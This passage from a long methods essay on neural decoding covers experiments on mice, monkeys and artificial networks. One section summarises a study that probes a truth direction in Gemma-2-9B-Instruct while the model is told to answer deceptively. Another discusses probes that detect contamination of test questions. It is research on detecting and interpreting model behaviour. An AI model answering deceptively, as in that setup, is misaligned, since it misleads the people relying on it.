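A second experiment shows why such a control is needed. It relied on the fact that neurons tend to respond less to a repeated stimulus. If neurons distinguish two faces, switching between them should keep the response high. Changing the identity had no consistent effect, but neither did changing the viewpoint, although the neurons were known to encode both. Dubois concluded that the experiment probably had too little statistical power, so its null result for identity means little.

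A successful positive control can mislead if it is easier to detect than the target. Decoding viewpoint was a good test of the equipment, but it was weak evidence that the method could detect a signal carried by scattered neurons. Ideally, the control should match the target in strength and arrangement. Researchers rarely know the arrangement in advance, but they can add an artificial signal of known strength to real recordings and check whether the decoder detects it.

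The amount of data determines how small an effect a study can detect. Each scanned monkey saw 100 blocks of faces. If these were independent tests, a decoder guessing among four men would be right about 25 times, and it would need at least 33 correct answers to be significantly better than chance at the 5% level. A decoder with a true accuracy of 40% would reach that threshold about 94% of the time, but one with a true accuracy of 30% would reach it only about 29% of the time. A null result would therefore be good evidence against an accuracy of 40% but very weak evidence against 30%. A report of a null result should include the largest accuracy compatible with the data.

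That limit applies only to the decoder that the researchers used. As the Othello probes showed, a nonlinear decoder may succeed where a linear one fails, so claiming that information is absent requires testing several types of decoder. Dubois also measured how similar the responses to different photographs were to one another, and compared these similarities between the neurons and the scans. The match depended almost entirely on viewpoint, as the first decoder's results would suggest. But more analyses of the same scans can't recover information that averaging within voxels has removed.

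The same caution applies to a less prominent result from Kamitani and Tong. Their orientation decoder did no better than guessing in MT+, an area associated with motion. They took this as consistent with the area's greater sensitivity to motion than to form. That is reasonable, but neurons with scattered orientation preferences would have given the same result.

A null result is easier to interpret in an artificial network, where the recording loses nothing. Researchers can sometimes prove that the information is absent, as with velocity in the networks that received a single video frame. Otherwise, a null result may still reflect the limits of the data or the decoder.

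### Neurons that follow the price of Bitcoin

Decoders can also succeed when the activity and the target are unrelated. Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, took public recordings of 40,010 neurons in 58 mice and compared each neuron's firing rate, minute by minute, with the price of Bitcoin at the time. The correlation was statistically significant for 70.5% of the neurons. A series of random numbers correlated significantly with 4.9% of them, about the 5% expected by chance.

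These correlations arise because both firing rates and prices drift slowly. If a neuron's rate rises steadily for an hour while the price falls steadily, the two have a strong negative correlation, and 60 one-minute samples make it look highly significant. But the usual test assumes that the samples are independent, and here they amount to little more than a single observation that one quantity went up and the other went down. When Meijer removed the slow part of the price changes, far fewer neurons correlated with the price.

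Firing rates can also drift for technical reasons. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives the example of an electrode that shifts and loses a neuron after the first 100 trials. If stimuli happened to appear mostly on the left during those trials, the neuron will seem to encode the left side.

This problem affects research on learning, where the quantities of interest often change slowly. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, examined claims that neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, encode how much reward an animal expects from each action. They applied the usual analysis to recordings from other experiments, paired with unrelated expected rewards. The analysis wrongly classified 36% of neurons in monkey motor cortex and 23% in rat auditory cortex as encoding these values, similar to the share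 reported for the striatum.

Cross-validation does not prevent the error. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten drifting neurons over 200 trials and used them to predict an unrelated variable. In one version the variable switched between two values every 50 to 70 trials, and in the other it drifted like the neurons. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulations in which the neurons improved predictions on held-out trials:

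| Held-out trials | Switching variable | Drifting variable |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 100% | 100% |
| Blocks of successive trials | 54% | 92% |
| Later than all the training trials | 1% | 61% |

Holding out whole blocks is better than splitting the data at random, but it is not enough. Drift that lasts the whole session affects both the training and test blocks, so a chance relation in one often continues in the other.

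The session permutation test deals with this by using behaviour from other sessions. The experimenter decodes each session's behaviour from the neural activity recorded at the same time and adds up the errors. The experimenter then pairs each session's neural activity with behaviour from a different session, refits the decoders and adds up the errors again. The mismatched pairs contain the same slow drifts but no real link between activity and behaviour. If the correct pairing gives clearly smaller errors than the mismatched ones, drift alone is an unlikely explanation. Five sessions can be paired in 120 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008.

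Meijer ran a version of this test with Bitcoin prices from 1,000 other times as the substitutes, and the share of significant neurons fell to 5.6%. When the prices were instead shuffled minute by minute, 41.5% of neurons were still significant, because shuffling destroys the drift in the prices and makes the test too easy to pass.

The sessions have to be comparable, because if some animals perform better and also happen to have more neurons recorded, the correct pairing of activity with behaviour can score best without any link between the two within a session. Harris therefore prefers experiments in which the experimenter sets the variable at random, such as the side on which a stimulus appears. The experimenter can then generate new sequences by the same random rule and test whether the activity predicts the real sequence better than the generated ones. *Conditional Randomization Tests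 for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) extends this approach to experiments in which the stimuli depend on what the animal did earlier.

### Position in untrained networks

A decoder can also recover real information that reveals little about what a system has learned. Luo, Mok and Love studied image-recognition networks and found that untrained networks, whose weights were random, contained units resembling place cells, the hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. They could also decode spatial position from these untrained networks.

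Two nearby positions in a room give similar views, and a layer with random weights usually turns similar images into similar activations. The activations therefore change gradually with position, which is enough for a decoder to recover position. Some units will also happen to respond most to the view from one part of the room, and plotting their activity on a floor plan would show something like a place cell. The randomly connected model of motor cortex produced orderly tuning to hand position for a similar reason.

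The decoder's success shows that the activations contain information about position, but not that the network learned to represent space or that place-like units exist for navigation. As with the Othello networks, testing whether the representation was learned requires comparing the decoder's score with its score before training. An equally high score before training does not show that the trained network doesn't use information about position, since training may have left useful information in place. Brains have no exact equivalent of this baseline, so the finding is a reason for caution about place cells but not evidence that the hippocampus is wired at random.

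### When the two sets of text differ

A decoder that compares two groups of texts may detect any difference between them. This is a serious problem for tests of contamination, the presence of evaluation questions in a language model's training data. A contaminated model may score well because it has memorised the answers. One way to check for contamination is to train a probe on the model's activations to separate questions the model may have seen from questions it cannot have seen.

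Researchers often choose the unseen texts by date, taking material published after the model's training. But newer texts also mention different events and use different words. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, cites earlier work by Das and colleagues in which a classifier separated such sets well without any access to the model. A control task with random labels would not reveal this, because the difference in topic is real and easy to learn. (Some data sets for probing truth and deception have a similar flaw.)

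Braun compares an earlier probe's results on two kinds of data. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a seen text above an unseen one, so guessing gives 50%. The probe scored 69.8% when the seen and unseen texts were separated by date. It scored 54.0% and 51.9% on models that researchers had deliberately contaminated, where the seen and unseen questions came from the same source. The two tests used different models and texts, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of dates exactly, but it suggests that much of the higher score came from differences between the seen and unseen texts themselves.

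Braun's remedy is to compare the probe with the best classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets, and to count only the probe's advantage over that classifier. In simulations without contamination, testing the size of this advantage directly gave false alarms between 3% and 99% of the time, depending on the size of the control set. Braun therefore tested how the advantage changes from layer to layer, after subtracting an estimate of the change that surface differences alone would produce. In simulations, this version kept false alarms at the intended rate and had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one to two percentage points in accuracy.

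On real language models, the estimate that Braun subtracted was too uncertain. Between repetitions, it varied by 1.3 to 1.56 times the total variation that the original test allowed for. If the two sources of variation are independent, the true uncertainty is 1.6 to 1.9 times what the test assumed. The one apparently significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 when Braun included the extra variation.

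The final protocol found no contamination in any comparison, even those with the deliberately contaminated models that served as its positive control. Its other null results are therefore poor evidence that a model has not seen the test questions. Braun leaves open whether language models carry a general signal of having seen a text before.

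## Whether the system uses what can be decoded

A decoder can pass every test described so far and still pick up information that the rest of the system ignores. The system uses that information if changing it changes behaviour to match. Suppose a decoder can use activity in a monkey's visual cortex to classify dots on a screen as moving left or right, and the monkey reports the direction with an eye movement. If an experimenter changes the activity during leftward motion to the pattern that rightward motion normally produces, a monkey that uses this activity should report rightward motion more often.

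A drop in performance is weaker evidence, because silencing an area that keeps the monkey alert would also cause errors, even if the area carried no information about the dots. *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception* (Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) calls such an area permissive, and calls an area instructive if it supplies the information the animal bases its choice on.

### What recordings can show about causes

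Intervening in a brain is difficult, so researchers often draw causal conclusions from recordings alone. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) sets out which of these conclusions are justified. The answer depends on both the type of model and the order of events. Experimenters can randomize a stimulus that comes before the brain activity, but not a movement or choice that follows it.

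Their rules apply to single features of the activity, such as one neuron's firing rate. A neuron is relevant to an encoding model if its activity varies with the stimulus or behaviour. It is relevant to a decoder if the best possible decoder using all the recorded neurons would do worse without it.

| Experiment | Model | If the neuron is relevant | If it is not relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus, then activity | Encoding | The stimulus affects it | The stimulus does not affect it |
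| Stimulus, then activity | Decoding | No conclusion | No conclusion |
| Activity, then behaviour | Encoding | It may be a cause of the behaviour | It is not a cause of the behaviour |
| Activity, then behaviour | Decoding | No conclusion | No conclusion |

When experimenters choose stimuli at random, an encoding model can show definitively that a stimulus affects neural activity, because the randomness rules out any other explanation for the relationship. A relationship between neural activity and behaviour is less conclusive, because something else may drive both. For example, if neuron A activates an arm muscle and also excites neuron B, B's activity will vary with the movement without contributing to it.

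A decoder may need a neuron that the stimulus does not affect, as in the earlier example where subtracting B cancelled the noise in A. It may also do without a neuron that matters. If B excites A and A activates the muscle, B is a cause of the movement, but a decoder that already has A gains nothing from B. (The decoder's overall success is still informative. If the experimenter chose the stimulus at random and the decoder can recover it, the stimulus must have affected something in the population.)

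Comparing an encoding model with a decoder can reveal more than either does alone. If a neuron is relevant to the encoding model but not to the decoder, the stimulus affects it only through other recorded neurons. Weichwald and colleagues applied this rule to scalp recordings from 18 people who were told either to rest or to plan a reach. They concluded that the instruction directly affected rhythms of 8 to 14 Hz over sensorimotor or visual areas, and affected other areas, including the anterior cingulate cortex, only indirectly. But they treated a feature as irrelevant to the decoder when they lacked evidence that it helped, so with more data some of the indirect effects might have turned out to be direct.

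The rules also assume that the activity of each neuron that helps cause a behaviour varies with that behaviour, even when the neuron is considered alone. If a movement follows the exclusive-or of two neurons, as the target did in the earlier example, neither neuron's activity alone varies with it, so a model that tests one neuron at a time would wrongly rule out both.

Under these rules, researchers can use Goodman's single-neuron models to identify motor-cortex neurons that might help set the hand's posture during grasping, but not to confirm that any of them do.

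### Intersection information

Recordings are more informative if they include both the stimulus and the animal's choice on every trial. But Panzeri and colleagues show that activity can predict both without the animal using it to choose.

In their example, an animal has to move left after a green stimulus and right after a blue one. Two neurons both fire their first spike earlier for green than for blue. Suppose the spikes come about 20 milliseconds after a green stimulus and about 40 after a blue one, with a few milliseconds of random variation. On one green trial the times are 18 and 22, and on another 23 and 19. An experimenter who knows when the stimulus appeared can add the two times from each trial, get 40 and 42, and conclude that both stimuli were green, since blue would give about 80.

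The animal's downstream circuits, however, may have no record of when the stimulus appeared, and so can only compare the neurons' spike times with each other. The animal moves left if the first neuron fires earlier and right if the second does, so it gets the first trial right and the second wrong. The spike times predict the colour almost perfectly and the choice perfectly, but the animal performs at chance because its choice depends on the difference between the times and the colour affects only their sum.

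Intersection information measures the part of the stimulus information that also informs the choice. In its simplest form, it is the share of trials on which a decoder identifies the stimulus correctly and the animal also chooses correctly. If the decoder and the animal are each right on 80% of trials and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of trials. A share of 74% would mean that the animal is more likely to choose correctly when the neural signal is accurate. The highest possible share is 80%, when both make their errors on the same trials. *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant* (Pica, Piasini and colleagues, 2017) develops a version based on information theory.

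An older method compares how the decoder's and the animal's performance change as the task gets harder. For slow vibrations on the skin, decoding from spike counts matched monkeys' performance better than decoding from spike times, which suggested that the monkeys relied on counts. But this method averages performance over trials, and the averages can match even if the animal ignores the decoded signal. If the two neurons in the example also fired more spikes for blue and the animal used only the counts, making the colours harder to distinguish would both weaken the spike-time signal and worsen the animal's performance.

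Intersection information can also be misleading when signals are correlated. If an area receives a copy of the signal behind the choice, errors in decoding its activity will match the animal's errors, even if no downstream area uses the copy. Panzeri and colleagues therefore treat the measure as a way to choose what to test. To run the test, the experimenter must set the activity directly, which breaks its correlation with the other signals.

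### Decoding choices from the parietal cortex

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) once seemed a likely place for a monkey to decide which way dots are moving. As the monkey watches, the firing of many LIP neurons tracks the accumulating evidence for one direction and predicts the monkey's choice. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from LIP and from the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion, and then temporarily silenced each area with a drug.

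Fluctuations in LIP activity correlated strongly with the monkeys' choices, while those in MT correlated only weakly. But silencing MT severely impaired the monkeys' judgements, and silencing LIP had no measurable effect on them. Ranking the two areas by how well their activity predicted the choices would have put LIP above MT, the opposite of the order the silencing results suggested. Katz and colleagues concluded that the decision signals in LIP may reflect secondary processes.

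Another possibility is that other areas took over. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue on one side of the brain in four monkeys and tracked the effect from trial to trial. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

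All four monkeys made fewer choices towards the side opposite the silenced area in the first 100 trials. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they were right about 60% of the time when the correct target was on that side, compared with 80% to 100% when it was on the other. The bias faded and was nearly gone by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. It also shrank from session to session in the three monkeys that received the same drug as in the earlier study.

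Compensation of this kind does not fully explain the earlier null result, because Katz and colleagues found no effect at any stage of their sessions. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that the smaller injections in that experiment left many of the relevant neurons active, which would have weakened the effect and allowed faster compensation. They also suggest that its highly visible moving elements gave the monkeys less reason to accumulate evidence over time. Higher doses produced a larger bias in Jeurissen and colleagues' fourth monkey, which received a different treatment. This fits the first suggestion, but nobody has compared the two injection sizes in the same animals and task.

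The bias was in the direction LIP's activity predicts, since its neurons tend to signal choices towards the opposite side. However, a general neglect of that side would produce the same bias, and two monkeys still neglected treats there at the end of the experiment, after their decisions about the stimuli had recovered. Silencing also had no consistent effect on how well the monkeys distinguished the stimuli. The experiment is therefore good evidence that LIP influences these choices, but weaker evidence that monkeys use its signal of accumulated evidence.

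Electrical stimulation gives more specific evidence. In an experiment that Jeurissen and colleagues cite, stimulating LIP neurons associated with one target slightly increased choices of that target. It also changed response times by about as much as expected from a change in those neurons' firing rates.

When two areas carry the same signal, silencing one may not change behavior, even if the brain uses both and does not adapt to the loss. Suppose each area carries a signal of +1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion, and the monkey chooses according to the sign of their average. Silencing one area during rightward motion sets its signal to 0 and lowers the average to 0.5, so the monkey still chooses right. If the experimenter instead drives that area to −2, the average becomes −0.5 and the monkey chooses left. Replacing a signal with a conflicting one can therefore show that the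 brain uses it, even when removing the signal would not.

A change in behaviour after an area is silenced doesn't prove that the silenced neurons carried the relevant information. Silencing one area can also disturb others that depend on its input.

### Signals across the mouse brain

In *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex in a visual decision*, Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021) trained mice to compare the contrast of patterns on their left and right and report the decision by turning a wheel. Activity related to the movement appeared across the whole upper surface of the cortex, but activity related to the patterns was mostly limited to visual areas and one frontal area, the secondary motor cortex.

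They then used light to silence different sites. The mice's choices shifted only when the silenced site was in the visual areas or the secondary motor cortex, and the effect was larger at sites that encoded the patterns more strongly. How strongly a site encoded the patterns therefore predicted its importance for the decision well, but whether it carried movement signals did not. Movement signals may have been so widespread because they can reach an area after the mouse has already decided. The same concerns about redundancy apply to the sites where silencing had no effect.

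*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (International Brain Laboratory, 2025) extended the recordings to most of the brain, covering 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas of 139 mice as they performed a similar task. Signals about the visual stimulus appeared in a limited set of areas, while activity correlated with the upcoming movement almost everywhere. The study did not test which areas the mice needed for the task, so under the rules above it identifies only possible causes of the movement. Because so many areas have a movement signal, finding one in another area is weak evidence that the area helps to produce the choice.

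### Amnesic probing

Silencing part of a brain removes all its signals at once, which limited what the mouse reaching experiment could show. In an artificial network, researchers can try to remove one kind of information and leave the rest. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced a method for this called amnesic probing.

The researcher first trains a linear probe for a property, such as whether a word is a noun. The probe's weights, w, define a direction in the space of activations. The next step is to remove the part of each activation, h, that lies along this direction. Barez and colleagues give the formula:

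new h = h − (h · w ÷ ‖w‖²) w

Here h · w is the probe's weighted sum and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If h is (3, 1) and w is (1, 1), the weighted sum is 4 and the squared weights add up to 2, so the procedure subtracts (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1). The probe's weighted sum is now zero, as it is for any activation after this procedure.

Other directions may carry the same property, so the researcher keeps training new probes and removing the directions they find until a new probe does no better than guessing, as Joseph and colleagues did for direction of motion. The researcher then runs the rest of the network on the altered activations. If the output changes more than it does after removing the same number of random directions, the network probably depended on something in the removed directions.

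Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They found that probe accuracy for a property did not correlate with how much removing that property affected the model's predictions.

The first objection to amnesic probing is that it may not remove the property completely. If the property is the exclusive-or of two on-off units, a linear probe can't find it, so the procedure stops before removing anything. A later layer could still compute the property from the two units.

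Removing a probe's direction may also damage other information. For example, a probe for whether a film review is positive may give some weight to length if positive reviews in its training data tend to be longer. Removing its direction then also removes information about length, and if the network's output changes, either property could be responsible. Kumar and colleagues proved in 2022 that probes are likely to rely on such extra features even when the property's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. They also showed that, in the worst case, removal can destroy everything the network needs for its task.

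Canby and colleagues (2025) called the two requirements completeness and selectivity, and found a trade-off between them in all the methods they tested. A method that removes more of the target property also tends to do more damage to other properties. A change in behaviour is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher checks how much of the target property remains and which other properties were damaged.

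If behaviour doesn't change, the network may still use the information. Barez and colleagues point out that a redundant copy or an alternative pathway can preserve the output, as in the example with two brain areas. They also describe activation patching, which replaces the information instead of removing it. The researcher runs the network on an input that has the property, copies the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction, and inserts it into a run on an input without the property. The researcher then checks whether the output changes accordingly.

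This is closer to the definition of use because it predicts a particular change in the output. The Othello experiments met a similar standard when they edited the encoded board.

### Which parts of a truth probe matter

A probe's direction can affect behaviour even if many of the components it weights do not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google. They gave the model factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and checked whether it answered "True" or "False".

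They decomposed the activations at layer 20 with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, here 16,384 directions called features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how much a small change in each would shift the model's preference for "True" over "False".

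The two rankings had little in common. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both, although fewer than one would be expected by chance. The overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of the top 16 to the top 200 features.

They then removed sets of features and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. A further comparison used 16 features in every set and averaged over five repetitions:

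| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Those contributing most to the probe's output | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| Those high in both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Those best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Those to which the answer was most sensitive | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The paper's title suggests a sharper separation than these results support. Removing the probe's direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction affected behaviour, as Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge. The set in the first row, with only 16 features, flipped almost as many. The researchers selected this set only by how much each feature contributed to the probe's output, without using the model's answers, and it had the largest effect on both the probe and the model.

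Alignment with a probe is a poor guide to how much a feature matters because it ignores how active the feature is. A feature can point in nearly the same direction as the probe but rarely be active. This is another reason not to treat a decoder's weights as a map of what matters.

The gap between the shared and probe-only features was also smaller in a stricter test, in which the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for the probe-only features.

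It is also unclear whether the flips reflect the use of information about truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way. Tiwari and colleagues regard this consistency as evidence that the features control the answer. But the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, so many more answers could change in that direction. The removal changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones, which is still a difference but a smaller one.

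The model's answers were correct 40% of the time before the removal and 33% afterwards. They were neither reliably true nor reliably false, although the probe could separate true from false statements almost perfectly. Much of the information the probe recovered had little influence on the answers.

The study covers one model, one layer, one autoencoder and one kind of question. The autoencoder reproduced the activations only approximately, and another one might divide them into different features. One case is enough to refute the assumption that the features best aligned with a probe must be the ones the model uses, but it cannot show how often the two sets of features differ, or whether they would differ as much for another property.

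### When the probe and the intervention agree

Probes and interventions sometimes agree. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both text and images. They calculated the direction between the model's average representations of text and of images, and removed that direction while the model answered text-only questions.

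Removing the direction at layer 5, where removal had its largest effect, lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on questions about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. Accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6 points. Removing this direction had a larger selective effect than removing any of 101 random directions. A probe at layer 5 that received only the activation's position along this direction told the two kinds of question apart with 100% accuracy.

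The agreement is weaker than it looks. The two kinds of question use different words, so almost any probe can separate them, and a probe on the full activations scored 100% at every layer. Even in the early layers, the chosen direction scored at most about one standard deviation above random directions. Its probes averaged 94% over the first seven layers, but removing the direction at any one of the first five lowered performance by no more than six points. The probe therefore identified a broad region that included layer 5 rather than layer 5 specifically.

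The probe also decoded the type of question, whereas answering correctly requires tracking a position. When Zhang and colleagues tested for position directly, a probe on the full activations at layer 5 predicted whether the steps ended ahead of or behind the start with 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer. The direction whose removal had an effect was a poor predictor of whether the steps ended ahead or behind.

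Losing track of the position may also not explain the size of the drop. The navigation questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that guessed would be right about half the time. Chameleon's accuracy fell from 42.0% to 14.4%, so many of its answers must have been invalid or systematically wrong. The intervention shows that the model depends on this direction to answer these questions, but not that the direction encodes the position.

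In two other models, probe accuracy did not match the effect of removing a direction. BAGEL has separate pathways for understanding and generating images. In the understanding pathway, a probe along the direction separating text from images distinguished the two kinds of question with 73% accuracy, well above random directions, but removing that direction had no significant selective effect on spatial questions. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the corresponding direction at layer 8 had a strong effect. A probe along that direction was only 54% accurate, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions, so a search that kept only the most decodable directions would have discarded it.

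## From decodable to represented

Silencing and removal experiments can show that a system uses some information. Saying that its activity represents something is a stronger claim, because a representation stands for something and can misrepresent it. Researchers in decoding studies often infer representation from a decoder's success alone. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the principle behind this inference the decoder's dictum. It holds that being able to decode information from patterns of neural activity is strong evidence about what those patterns represent.

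Ritchie and colleagues argue that the dictum is false even if a representation is understood modestly, as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information.

### The argument for the dictum

Researchers seldom say why they accept the dictum, so Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning:

1. If a decoder can tell experimental conditions apart, the patterns of activity contain information about the conditions.
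2. If patterns of activity represent a condition, there is some way to decode it from them.
3. A representation is a state that carries information about what reliably causes it, in a format the system can use.
4. Linear decoders resemble the way the brain reads its own activity, so what they can read is in a format the brain can use.
5. Success with a linear decoder is therefore good evidence that the patterns represent what it decodes.

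They accept premise 1, but it leaves open which information the decoder used, as the dispute over orientation decoding in V1 shows.

They also accept premise 2, but it only supports inferring decodability from representation, and the dictum needs the reverse inference. The premise also doesn't guarantee that a particular method will work, as the failure to decode facial identity from AM with fMRI showed.

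They grant premise 3 for the sake of argument, although carrying information is a much weaker condition than representing. Their main objection would stand even if the information neural activity carries determined what it represents.

That objection is to premise 4. Many neuroscientists distrust nonlinear decoders because these can extract information the brain could not. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear decoders are "greedy" too, and will exploit almost any difference between the conditions. A neuron may well compute a weighted sum, but it need not receive the signals the experimenter recorded or weight them as the decoder does. The experimenter may also know things the brain does not, such as when a stimulus appeared, as in the earlier example of green and blue stimuli.

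The dictum fails even when restricted to the area where decoding works best. Ritchie and colleagues cite an fMRI study in which Seymour and colleagues decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from MT+, an area specialised for motion. Yet most neurons in MT+ signal the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1.

Successful decoding can still be some evidence of representation, but its strength depends on how often decoding succeeds without representation. Suppose decoding succeeds in 90% of areas that represent a property and in 60% of areas that do not. Success then multiplies the odds of representation by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, which raises a probability of 50% to only 60%. If decoding succeeded in 5% of the areas that do not represent the property, the probability would rise to 95%. Nobody knows the true rates, but the examples from V1 suggest that success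 without representation is common.

### Tying the decoder to behaviour

One remedy is to check whether decoding predicts what the subject does. In a 2007 study by Williams and colleagues, people in a scanner judged the shapes of objects. Shape could be decoded from both early visual areas and the lateral occipital cortex, an area further along the visual pathway. The shape information was stronger on trials with correct answers only in the lateral occipital cortex, which suggests that people's answers depended on the information there.

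Ritchie and colleagues consider such a link valuable but insufficient. Information in a brain area may correlate with behaviour even if later areas cannot directly read the format it is in. They therefore propose testing whether the decoded activity behaves as a psychological model of how people make the decision requires.

Their main example comes from signal detection theory, in which an observer compares the evidence with a boundary and responds more slowly when the two are close. A linear decoder also has a boundary. Suppose it outputs "animal" when its weighted sum is above zero, and the sum is 3 for one picture of a dog and 0.5 for another. The decoder is right both times, but if people decide in a similar way, they should recognise the first dog faster. Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues found, in experiments with fMRI and with magnetic recordings from the scalp, that people responded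 faster to objects whose activity patterns lay further from the boundary.

Another approach tests whether things that people judge to be similar also produce similar brain activity. Sha and colleagues asked people to rate how alike various animals and objects were, then looked for brain areas where activity followed those ratings. In these areas, a gradual scale from less to more animate described the activity better than a sharp division between animate and inanimate things.

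These tests are harder to pass than a test of accuracy because they depend on how the activity is arranged. But Ritchie and colleagues concede that the results are not enough to establish representation. A blurred picture, for example, could both weaken activity throughout the visual system and slow the response. Distance from the boundary would then predict reaction time even in an area the decision does not depend on. Comparing repeated presentations of the same picture would remove this explanation, but only an intervention could show that the area does more than receive a copy of the signal that drives the decision.

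### Which property the activity represents

Even if the brain uses a pattern of activity, it may be unclear what the pattern represents. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, imagine an experiment in which all the living things shown are small and all the non-living things are large. A decoder trained to separate living from non-living things would work equally well if someone relabelled the pictures "small" and "large".

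More pictures, such as ones of large animals and small tools, could separate these two properties. Gessell and colleagues reply that some other property could always coincide with the labels. That is true of any finite experiment, and in practice a researcher has to rule out only the plausible alternatives.

The decoder's mistakes do not settle what the brain activity represents. If the decoder classifies a cow as "non-living", it is wrong, but if its outputs were labelled by size instead, the same output would be "large", which is correct. The person in the scanner may also have recognised the cow, in which case only the decoder was wrong.

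### What it takes to be wrong

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. Information in this strict sense cannot be false, but a representation can, so representing something must take more than carrying information about it. Many philosophers appeal to function to explain the difference. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) contrasts a thermometer with a rock. Both carry information, but only the thermometer has the function of indicating temperature.

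Tree rings are more like the rock. A forester can work out a tree's age by counting its rings, but a tree may fail to grow a ring in a severe drought, so a 50-year-old tree may have 49. The mistake about its age is then the forester's and not the tree's, because nothing the tree does depends on the number of rings.

A thermostat is a borderline case of representation. In a simple one, a metal strip bends as it warms and turns off the heating at 20°C. If someone puts a lamp next to it, the strip may reach 22°C while the room is at 15°C, and the heating stays off. The strip's bend controls the heating but doesn't match the temperature of the room. This counts as an error only because the designers meant the bend to indicate the room's temperature, since it still accurately indicates the strip's own. Anyone who denies that a thermostat represents temperature will have to require more of a representation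 than that it is used and can be in error.

An animal that misjudges where its hand is makes a clearer case, because the purpose does not come from a designer. According to *Visuo-proprioceptive recalibration and the sensorimotor map*, the brain estimates the hand's position by combining vision with signals from the muscles and joints:

estimated position = w × seen position + (1 − w) × felt position

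Suppose w, the weight given to vision, is 0.7. A monkey's hand is at 0 cm and feels as if it is there, but a dummy arm makes it appear to be at 10 cm. The estimated hand position is then 7 cm. If the monkey reaches for a target at 20 cm, it will move its hand 13 cm and stop 7 cm short. The mistaken estimate explains the direction and size of the error.

Some neurons might contribute to such an estimate. *Neural dynamics of causal inference in the macaque frontoparietal circuit* cites recordings of parietal neurons that responded both to the real position of a monkey's arm and to the seen position of a dummy arm. These recordings do not show that the monkey's reaches depend on those neurons.

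The example also shows that a decoder's accuracy can mislead researchers about which signal guides the reach. In ordinary conditions, the hand's true and estimated positions nearly coincide, so a decoder trained on either will do well. With the dummy arm, a decoder reading the monkey's estimate would return 7 cm and seem 7 cm off. A decoder that returned the true position would score better but would be reading a signal that does not guide the monkey's reach. To find the representation that does, researchers should look for activity whose errors match the animal's.

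### Criteria for artificial networks

Artificial networks allow more direct tests. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses this information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

Suppose BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher first trains a probe to predict parts of speech from BERT's activations, which tests whether they contain that information. To test whether BERT uses it, the researcher then changes the activation so that the probe becomes less certain while probes for other properties give nearly the same outputs. For example, if the probe assigns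 90% to "verb" and 10% to "noun", the entropy is 0.47 bits, and moving the split to 50:50 raises it to 1 bit. If BERT's classifications get worse after such changes, it was using the part-of-speech information.

To test for misrepresentation, the researcher instead moves the probe's answer towards "noun". If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original activation had misrepresented the word. Harding distinguishes misrepresentation from a lack of information, which would leave the probe's output with high entropy. A probe that assigns 90% probability to the wrong answer has the same low entropy as one that assigns 90% to the right answer.

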